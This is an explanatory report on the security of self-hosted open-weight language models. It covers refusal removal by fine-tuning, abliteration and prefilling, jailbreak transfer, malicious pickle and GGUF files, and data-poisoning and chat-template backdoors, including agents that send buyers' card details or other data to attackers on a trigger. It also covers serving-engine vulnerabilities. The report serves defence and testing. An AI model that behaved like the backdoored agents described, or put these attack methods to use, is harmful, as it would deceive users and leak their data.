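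Independent tests support that finding. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including fine-tuning and changes to the models' internal state. They scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 by how fully the replies answered the request, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

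### Whether developers can prevent it

Some developers and researchers have used tamper-resistant training to try to make refusals survive changes to the weights. One strategy is to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, for example by simulating an attack during training and rewarding the model if it still refuses afterwards. Another is to make the model lose its general abilities when someone trains it to be harmful.

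Both strategies are vulnerable because the developer has to finish the defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four models by continuing one ordinary fine-tuning attack for longer. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the fastest training speed, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

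One defence, VAA, did keep the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model was less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 without the defence. The attack made three passes through one dataset, so a longer or different attack might have succeeded.

An attacker may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests prefilling and abliteration against two defences, SEAM and TAR. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B.

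| Version of the model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

In the abliteration figures, a request counts as a success if any of 96 altered versions of the model complied. With one version, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. TAR therefore offers some protection here, but it can reduce the model's knowledge. Hossain and colleagues tested a published TAR model that scored about 0.18 on their knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

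Kuo and colleagues added abliteration to the attacks simulated in training. This cut attackers' success rates by 10% to 20%, but many attacks still worked.

Developers could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing refusals reveals less. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had the full amount. A modest reduction therefore seems to achieve little, though more thorough filtering might still work.

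On current evidence, tamper-resistant training can delay someone who wants to misuse the model, but it shouldn't count as lasting protection. It does even less against an intruder on the shop's server, because someone who can alter the model file can usually replace it with a different model. The shop needs to control who can write to its files and check them for changes.

### Does practice on a copy help against the shop?

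The argument that open weights make a deployment easier to attack has three premises: the weights are public, attackers can therefore practise offline, unmonitored and without rate limits, and the attacks they find will work on the deployed copy. If all three hold, a hostile customer can use attacks he already knows will work in the shop's chat window.

The first premise is true of any open-weight model, whether the shop or a third party hosts it, so it is a reason to worry about open weights, not about self-hosting. The shop could make it harder for attackers to practise on an exact copy by keeping the name of its model secret or fine-tuning a private version. But *One Leak Away* (2025) argues that access to the original model increases the jailbreak risk for versions fine-tuned from it.

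Jaiswal and colleagues state the second premise in their discussion of open models, but they don't measure how much offline practice helps. A private copy clearly allows unlimited attempts. But the advantage over a closed model may be smaller than it seems, because attackers can sometimes search for attacks through an API too. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for two of four closed models without access to any weights.

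The third premise is the weakest. Prefilling, decoding changes, and fine-tuning don't carry over to the shop's copy, because the customer doesn't control it. Only hostile text can carry over, and the shop's copy differs from the practice copy in several ways.

A suffix that the attacker optimised for the bare model may stop working when the shop's system prompt comes before it. The attacker can reduce this problem by guessing the system prompt, getting the assistant to reveal it, or searching for a suffix that works with many different system prompts.

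The shop may also quantise the model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. This slightly changes the model's probabilities, so a finely tuned string of odd tokens might fail, but a persuasive story would probably still work. Struppek and colleagues successfully attacked some models at 4-bit precision, but they used prefilling and did not compare the same model at different precisions.

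Guardrails can block attacks that would have worked on the model. If the organisation uses a public guard model, though, attackers can download that too and practise against both models. Standard filters may not add much protection either. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences on small open-weight models and found that long prompts with many reasoning steps consistently got past the defences.

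None of these studies measures how many attacks that work on a public model still work after each successive change. That number could be small. Suppose a customer has found 100 prompts that work on his own copy. The shop's system prompt defeats 40 of them, quantisation defeats 10 more, and the guardrails stop 90% of the remaining 50, leaving five that work.

If the customer tries his prompts in random order, he will need about 17 attempts on average to find one of those five. If improvised attacks succeed once in 500 attempts, practice has cut the number of suspicious messages from about 500 to about 17, so the shop has much less chance to notice him and suspend his account.

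The attacker can therefore benefit even if the third premise is only partly true. The conclusion is plausible for jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, but the size of the attacker's gain is unknown. Practice on the model cannot get an attacker past limits that the application enforces in code, such as a cap on refunds.

To measure the effect for the shop's own assistant, a tester can find attacks on the public model, then replay them with the shop's system prompt, at the shop's numerical precision and finally through the guardrails, recording how many still work at each step.

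### Attacks that transfer to closed models

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully prevent offline practice, because an attacker can develop a prompt on an open-weight model and then send it to a closed one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to build suffixes that also worked on closed models. They reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4.

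Later papers report lower success rates on newer models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix built on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier method tested on GPT-5 scored 0%. The best new method reached 18.67% on GPT-5 and 46.67% on the older GPT-4.1.

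*JailBound* (2026) reports transfer rates for prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B. Among the Claude and GPT models tested, the rates range from 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 36.3% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1 at 32.9%. Several open-weight models were easier targets, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters at 50.2%. But two other open-weight Llama models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, were harder to attack than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with rates of 26.1% and 24.0%.

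Whether an attack transfers can also depend on the practice model and the type of attack. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on smaller open-weight models often failed on the largest one tested, so an attacker may do better by practising on a large model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks on a model's internal representations do not.

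All the closed targets in these studies now have successors. The FAR.AI leaderboard doesn't show how well the successors resist transferred attacks, because Timm and colleagues excluded gradient-based methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient from their tests. The safest assumption is that transfer has become harder but still works often enough for an attacker to try it.

### Prefilling and fine-tuning through an API

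A provider can give customers some of the same powers without releasing the weights. For example, Struppek and colleagues note that several provider APIs support prefilling. The provider can still filter the request and the reply, whereas someone misusing a private copy would switch those filters off. The shop's customers can use prefilling only if the shop's application lets them.

Hosted fine-tuning can also remove refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Providers have since screened training data for harmful examples, but Hossain and colleagues describe research in which attackers got around such screening by hiding the harmful behaviour or mixing a few bad examples into harmless data. Fine-tuning therefore remains a risk where a provider offers it, although success rates on open weights are weak evidence of the risk on any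 particular service.

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider keeps the altered model on its own servers, so it can add safety training, test the model before anyone uses it and withdraw it later. A buyer should check the provider's current documentation for both features, since the provider can change or remove them. If the shop fine-tunes a hosted model, it should also repeat its behavioural scans, because even training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

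### What defenders gain

The shop can also use the weights for testing. Its testers can run a gradient-based search against the exact model they deploy, with the real system prompt, and find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss. An attacker without the system prompt has to search under less realistic conditions. The testers also face no provider rate limits or account suspensions.

Self-hosters can also monitor the model's internal state, which Timm and colleagues recommend as one layer of defence. An experiment by Kuo and colleagues suggests why this might work. They removed refusals from a small Llama model and compared its internal states on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The states for the two groups were still clearly different before the model began to reply. During the reply, the states for successful jailbreaks became more like those for harmless requests, so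 a monitor may work better if it checks before the reply starts. The experiment compared the states visually in one small model and did not test a working monitor.

An operator can keep such a monitor private even though the model is public, so an attacker can practise against the model but not against the complete defence. The attacker may still learn about the monitor by sending messages to the live assistant, but the shop can see those messages and limit their number.

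Gradient searches and internal monitors require specialist staff, which a small shop may not have. A fixed model version is easier to use. The weights stay the same until the operator replaces them, so a tester can repeat last month's scan and attribute any difference to the prompt, the guardrails or another part of the system. To allow these comparisons, the shop should record the model file's cryptographic hash, the serving settings and the system prompt with every set of results.

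## What can be wrong with a downloaded model

The hash the shop records with each scan shows whether a model file has changed since then, but not whether the file was sound when it arrived. A downloaded file can run an attacker's code on the server that loads it. Its weights can contain hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase is in the prompt. The file can also be an altered version of a model that someone else tested, so the published safety results no longer apply. These faults need different checks, and a file can pass one and fail another.

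### Why loading a file can run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, relies on it. A pickle file holds a small program that rebuilds the saved object, and Python runs that program when it opens the file.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes how this works. The program in the file consists of simple instructions called opcodes. One opcode fetches a function by name from any Python library on the machine, and another calls the function with values from the file. A legitimate model uses these opcodes to rebuild its tables of weights. An attacker can use them to fetch a function that runs system commands and then, for example, send the server's passwords to an outside address. This happens during loading, before anyone sends a prompt, and the model may work normally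 afterwards.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, has no instruction for calling a function, so a file in this format can't call one when it is loaded. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory.

The other files in a model's repository can still contain code. If a model has an unusual architecture, the developer may supply Python files that define it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on an option to trust remote code, but some models won't load unless that option is on. A repository may also list extra packages to install, any of which could be malicious. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 such lists among the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text generation. The shop should read any custom code before running it and pin the version it downloads,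 because a later update could change the code.

Self-hosters with limited memory often use GGUF, a format that packs a quantised model into a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains metadata such as the chat template and a description of the architecture. The template is a program in the Jinja2 language that the serving engine runs on every request.

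In 2024, a security researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, placed no restrictions on templates, so a malicious one could run any code on the host. The library's developers fixed the flaw by restricting what templates could do. A malformed GGUF file can also exploit bugs in the program that reads it, such as a memory leak in Ollama.

### What file scanners catch and miss

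A static scanner reads a pickle file's opcodes without running them and lists the functions the file would import. It compares these with a blocklist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the file and records the system calls made during loading. PyTorch also has a restricted loader, on by default, that blocks any function not on its allowlist.

Pradhan and colleagues tested five free tools on 3,000 popular models, which they assumed were harmless, and 3,000 malicious models they built to evade detection.

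| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist and analysis of data flow | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist applied during loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records system calls | 2,681 | 0 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from attacks that avoid the listed functions, so they don't show that blocklists are useless against cruder malware. PickleScan caught all five files in a set that used an older trick, hiding one pickle inside another. But it caught only 7 of 57 files that misused functions from popular machine-learning libraries, and ModelScan caught none from either set. A blocklist can't cover every function that might do harm. In an example from *PickleBall* (2025), a malicious file wrote to disk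 through a less common Python library that ModelScan's list left out.

Fickling flagged 94% of the harmless models, so a flag from it is almost no evidence that a model is harmful. A pass is more useful, since all 166 models it passed were harmless.

ModelTracer had the best balance, but the malicious code runs during the scan, so the tester needs an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data. ModelTracer also missed the file-writing example in *PickleBall* because it doesn't class writing a file as malicious. Some malware can detect a test machine and do nothing there.

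PyTorch's loader completely stopped two of the three types of attack but caught only 39 of 1,000 models of the third type. In that type, the attacker persuades the user to install a tampered package that replaces a component on the loader's allowlist. The other two types would have worked if the user had switched the loader off, which some legitimate models require. In an earlier test, the loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face.

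All three types also require the user to install a package or download an extra file, so scanning only the model file misses part of the attack. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded samples to Hugging Face, one of the site's five scanners flagged two of the types, and none flagged the tampered package.

The number of malicious models on Hugging Face is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite a study with 91 malicious models from a scan of about 760,000, or one in 8,400. A scan with ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The samples differed, and each scan could count only what its tool recognised. Both rates are low enough that false alarms would far outnumber real detections in a scan of the whole site. If one model in 8,400 is malicious, a tool that wrongly flags 1.8% of harmless models, as PyTorch's loader did, would raise about 150 false alarms for every malicious model on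 the site.

A team that downloads one model can investigate a single alarm by hand and can avoid most of the problem by choosing safetensors files. If the developer offers only a pickle file, the team can convert it on an isolated machine and move only the converted weights to the server.

### Why a file scan cannot find a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its prompt contains a trigger, which makes it respond as the attacker intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malicious code. The attacker changes only the values of the model's weights and adds no commands to the file. The backdoored file therefore has the same structure as a clean one, and a scanner that looks for dangerous functions finds none.

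Behavioural scans can miss a backdoor because their prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. If the trigger is a random sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible sequences, so a scan that sends a million prompts would almost certainly miss it.

Other triggers are rare in testing but common in use. In *SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuned agent makes an extra tool call that sends data out when its system prompt contains a date in 2026. A tester in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong, but an application that puts the current date in every prompt would have triggered the backdoor throughout 2026. The agent's visible reply stays the same, so a scan that checks only replies would miss the leak even with the right date, though the extra call would appear in the tool log.

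### How few documents it takes

A backdoor can also get into a model without its developer's knowledge, because developers train on public web pages that anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many hostile documents an attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

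The team trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

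Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This is relevant to self-hosters who fine-tune on text from outside contractors or customers.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little damage. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data and make the backdoor survive the developer's later training. The study shows that a small amount of poison can be enough to backdoor the models it tested, but it does not measure how many published models have been poisoned.

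Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. When they continued training on clean data, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either, although a more specialised method has reduced them in some test models.

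### Searching for an unknown trigger

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned training examples unusually well. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

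The scanner then collects fragments that recur in these outputs. It puts each candidate *x* in front of ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score:

L(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ·L_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ·L_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ·L_div(*x*, *p*)]

The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt's tokens. The second measures how random the output is, and the third measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a narrow, unusual answer. The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

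Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models have.

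The last step also depends partly on knowing what harm to look for. To check for insecure code, the team used a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that sends data through a tool, as in *SilentCall*, would probably need its own test.

Many backdoors respond to inexact triggers, which helps the scanner find them. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. The scanner also focuses on fixed phrases, but *MetaBackdoor* describes a backdoor whose trigger doesn't depend on the content of the text.

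Another way to search for triggers is to calculate a statistic from the weights without running the model, as Khilar (2026) does in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, so weights can contain readable evidence that a malware scanner can't detect. But the test covered only two small models, and attackers who knew the statistic could train a model to defeat it.

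The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases that are close to the trigger but don't set off the backdoor, which gives an investigator a lead but no proof. Triggers based on meaning, such as any mention of a future year, are even harder to find. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered them from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

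A shop could run Microsoft's method on a model from an unfamiliar source and reject the model if the method reports a backdoor. A clean result would be weaker evidence, because the method misses some backdoors even in tests. The shop would still need the limits in its refund and email tools.

### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can create a backdoor without changing any weights by editing the chat template. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack in which the template adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt. Fogel and colleagues use a template that checks each user message for a trigger phrase and adds the attacker's instruction only when it finds one. Otherwise, the prompt is identical to the one the clean template would produce, so behavioural tests that don't include the phrase can't detect the backdoor.

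The attacker can choose a phrase that users type anyway, such as a polite request for precision. In the main experiment, the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers. Across 18 models, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and hardly changed otherwise. The attack also worked on three models in four serving engines, including vLLM and Ollama, because each engine runs the template before passing the prompt to the model.

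Fogel and colleagues also put a poisoned model into a web-shopping agent and asked it to make a purchase on a mock site. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attackers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In the three trials without the trigger, it sent nothing to that server.

Defences against prompt injection did little because most examine user messages or retrieved text, while the template puts its instruction in the system prompt. On one benchmark, a defence cut the attack's success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag a poisoned model that the team uploaded, because they look for malware and unsafe file formats. When the team reported the problem before publication, neither Hugging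 Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, committed to a fix.

A template is readable text, however, so these backdoors are much easier to find than ones in the weights. The shop can extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's official repository. The simplest form of the attack adds a block of fewer than ten lines.

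Fogel and colleagues think this comparison would raise too many false alarms at scale, because many organisations have legitimate reasons to customise their templates. That is a problem for a hub with 180,000 GGUF repositories, but the shop knows which changes it made and can reject any others. It can also discard the template in the file and give the serving engine the official one.

### When the served version differs from the tested one

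A developer's safety results apply to a particular version of a model. Self-hosters often run a different version, because developers typically publish full-precision weights and volunteers convert them into the smaller quantised files that people use. Even a conversion made in good faith can change how often the model refuses requests.

Quantisation rounds each weight. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16, so the rounding errors at 4 bits can be large. Most answers stay the same, but close decisions can change. Suppose the full-precision model assigns a 51% probability to starting its reply with a refusal and 49% to complying. At a temperature of zero it always picks the likelier option, so it refuses. If rounding moves two percentage points from refusal to compliance, the quantised model always complies. Rounding can also turn compliance into refusal. A request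 that the model refuses with 99% probability will probably be unaffected, so a scan made up of blatant requests could show no change even if the model now responds differently to borderline ones.

Fine-tuning changes the weights more directly, and Zhou and colleagues note that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. One likely reason is that such data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so it trains the model to comply but gives it almost no examples of refusing. If the shop fine-tunes its model on 5,000 polite answers about orders, the model could refuse fewer harmful requests. Mixing refusals into the training data may help.

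Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The result may inherit a skill from one parent but lose refusals that depended on another parent's exact weights. It could also inherit a backdoor from any parent. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. If those answers contain no refusals, the smaller model may not learn to refuse, even though it is named after a well-behaved parent. In both cases, a parent's scores are poor evidence about the new model.

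An attacker can also exploit rounding. Suppose a quantisation method rounds every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 to 0.3. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves after quantisation. He then retrains the full-precision model to behave well, keeping each weight inside the range that rounds to the same value. A tester who scans the full-precision model finds nothing, and the harmful behaviour returns when a user quantises the model. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024.

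The attacker has to know which quantisation method the user will choose, but the common methods are public. The quantised model misbehaves without a trigger phrase, so an ordinary behavioural scan of that version has a good chance of exposing the problem.

The shop therefore has to scan the exact version it serves, with the same weights, precision, adapters and chat template. It should repeat the scan after changing any of these. Running the same prompts before and after a conversion also shows whether the conversion caused a new failure.

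### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A match between a downloaded file's hash and the published one is only as trustworthy as the source of the published hash, because an intruder who replaces a file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash next to it.

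A digital signature addresses that problem. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record also describes how the file was made, including which weights it started from and which program quantised them.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the reference copy | Whether the reference copy is safe |
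| Valid signature | The holder of a certain key approved this file | Whether the key's owner is honest and kept the key safe |
| Signed provenance record | The signer's account of how the file was made | Whether the account is true and the source material was clean |

A model that learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned web pages would pass all three checks, because the developer released the weights with the backdoor already in them. The checks are better at catching changes made after release. For example, a tampered copy of the developer's file would fail the hash comparison.

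They work less well for a volunteer's GGUF file. Quantisation changes the file's contents, so even an honest conversion has a different hash from the original weights. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or build records. The shop can solve this by downloading the developer's safetensors files, checking their hashes, quantising them itself and recording the hash of the result. This takes some computing time but removes an unknown person from the supply chain.

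A customer who rents a model through an API doesn't load any of these files, so a malicious pickle can't run on her machines. But she can't use Microsoft's scanner, which doesn't work on models available only through an API, and she can't check a hash without the file. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit that compared Llama models at nine commercial hosts with the weights Meta had released. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the answers followed a different statistical distribution from those of the original weights.

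## Weaknesses in the software that serves a self-hosted model

Even a sound model file has to run in a serving engine, which is network software with the usual kinds of bugs. Suppose the online shop installs a version of vLLM with a flaw that lets strangers use the model without a key. The shop's testers, who have a valid key, send 1,000 hostile prompts, and 120 succeed. After the shop installs the fixed version, they repeat the test, and about 120 succeed again. The result barely changes because the test only checks the model's responses, and the flaw is in how the server controls access.

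### How a serving engine can fail

A serving engine listens on a network port, checks the caller's key if the operator has set one, and runs the model on each request. Many engines also download models, convert them to lower precision, fetch images from the web or split a large model across several machines. Each of these jobs needs code that handles data from outside, and that code can have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software.

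| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | The engine answers anyone who can reach its port | Strangers use or replace the model |
| Unsafe deserialisation | The engine rebuilds a Python object from network data and runs any code hidden in it | The attacker controls the server |
| Memory error | The engine reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a task | Other users' data leaks, or the server crashes |
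| Resource exhaustion | A small request triggers a huge amount of work | Customers can't get answers |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The engine fetches an address that the attacker chose | The attacker reaches internal systems |

vLLM's *Security* guide describes how a single request can exhaust a server's resources. By default, one request can include up to 16,384 independent answers. At 500 tokens per answer, the largest request would generate about 8.2 million tokens. The guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 answers for public servers, and at 128 the largest request would generate 64,000 tokens. The shop's customers can't exploit this if the application always requests one answer.

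Server-side request forgery (SSRF) can arise when a model accepts images. If a user supplies an image's web address, the engine downloads the file from inside the operator's network. An attacker can instead supply the address of an internal system that only the server can reach, such as the metadata service that cloud providers run for each machine, which may hold the server's credentials. vLLM lets the operator restrict downloads to a list of domains and refuse redirects to other sites.

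### The memory leak in Ollama

In May 2026, the security company Cyera published details of a memory error in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2026-7482, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. According to The Hacker News, the error was in the code that reads GGUF files.

A GGUF file states where each table of weights begins and how large it is. Vulnerable versions of Ollama used those figures without checking them when converting an uploaded model to a different precision. If a file listed a 10-megabyte table but contained only 10 kilobytes of data, Ollama would read the 10 kilobytes and then continue into whatever the server kept in adjacent memory. It would write all of this into the converted model, which the attacker could then have Ollama upload to their own server.

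None of these steps required a password or a prompt. The leaked memory could include API keys, system prompts, other users' conversations and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords). If engineers had connected a coding assistant such as Claude Code to the server, the memory could also include output from the assistant's tools. The attacker couldn't choose what leaked, since that depended on what was in memory at the time.

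Ollama 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates that release to 25 February and Cyera's disclosure to 5 May, almost ten weeks later. Operators who updated every month would have had the fix before the details became public, unlike those who waited for security news. Cyera's estimate of 300,000 affected servers is a rough count of Ollama servers reachable from the internet, so it probably includes some that already had the fix.

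Around the same time, the security company Striga described two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that version 0.17.1 did not fix. The updater didn't check an update's digital signature before installing it, and it let the update server's reply influence where the file was saved. An attacker who controlled that reply could make a program of their choice run whenever the user logged in. Controlling the reply is harder than reaching an open port, but the attack works even if Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine. Striga found versions up to 0.22.0 vulnerable, and the advice in May was to turn off automatic updates.

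### Copied code in vLLM and SGLang

An engine that splits its work across several processes or machines has to pass messages between them. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that several engines used pickle for these messages and accepted them over the network without authentication. Anyone who could connect could send an object containing malicious code, and the engine would run it. The danger is the same as with a malicious pickle model, but the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a file.

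The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) traces the pattern to Meta's Llama software, which Meta fixed in October 2024. By then, other projects had the same weakness, in some cases because developers had copied the code. A file in SGLang, another widely used engine, lists vLLM as its source, and the developers of Modular Max Server copied the same logic from both.

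NVIDIA fixed the flaw in TensorRT-LLM version 0.18.2 (CVE-2025-23254), and Modular also fixed its server. The vLLM developers left the flaw in the old engine (CVE-2025-30165) but made a newer engine without it the default, so an operator who switched back would become vulnerable again. SGLang's fixes were incomplete at the time of the report. *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, March 2026) reported SGLang flaws that could let an attacker run code on the server.

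vLLM had a different problem in 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0 had a flaw that let callers use the API without the key the operator had set. The code that checked keys depended on a Python web framework called Starlette, which put too much trust in what the web server told it about a request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.1.

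An operator could have set a strong key, confirmed that the server rejected requests without it, and still been open to this attack. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) credits the security company X41 with finding the flaw during a source code audit. The flaw also shows that updating an engine may mean updating the libraries it depends on.

### What vLLM's API key doesn't protect

Even with that flaw fixed, vLLM's key protects only some of the server's routes, which are paths at the end of its web address that lead to different functions. As of October 2026, according to the vLLM guide, the key covers only routes beginning with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere.

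The main chat route begins with /v1, so it requires the key, but the /invocations route gives access to the same model without it. On servers that generate text, the guide also lists unprotected routes for pausing the engine, cancelling other users' requests and updating the model's weights. A stranger who reached these routes could take the shop's assistant offline or change how it behaves.

An operator who tests only the chat route without a key would see the request rejected and might conclude that the whole server was locked. The documentation could also mislead them. A September 2026 copy of vLLM's *Security* listed one text-generation route both as protected and as a way to avoid authentication. The October copy no longer has this contradiction, but the operator still needs to try every route on the installed version without a key.

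The guide recommends putting vLLM behind a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives requests first and forwards only those for approved routes. If the shop's assistant needs only the chat route, the proxy can block all others, including any unprotected route that a later version adds. The proxy doesn't cover vLLM's optional gRPC interface, which uses a different port and has no authentication. The interface is off by default, and an operator who turns it on has to restrict access with a firewall.

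### Measuring how many servers are open

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but its local API has no login. If an operator changes one setting so that colleagues can connect, anyone else who can reach the port can connect too. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) says that Ollama's developers have no plans to add authentication. Other projects include a login but leave it off by default, according to The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), which describes a scan by the security company Intruder.

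Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, used the LENS framework to test how much strangers could do on these servers. In August 2025, they used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find servers running 16 kinds of software, then sent requests to each server's known routes. Of the live servers, 54.1% responded, and 75% of those (about 41% of all live servers) allowed API use without authentication.

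The 75% figure overstates the danger because the study counted a server as exploitable if a single route returned valid content, and for some routes a login page qualified. Dify and Open WebUI, two web applications for working with models, account for about 91% of the servers in this category. Liu and colleagues tried to enter both applications without logging in, and succeeded on no Dify servers and only 35 of 4,448 Open WebUI servers.

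The study found 1,811 live Ollama servers. Of these, 430 responded to its requests, and 417 of those allowed every step needed to replace a model. An attacker could delete the original model and create a new one with the same name and a hidden instruction to mislead users. The study provides almost no evidence about vLLM, because it found only six live vLLM servers and none responded.

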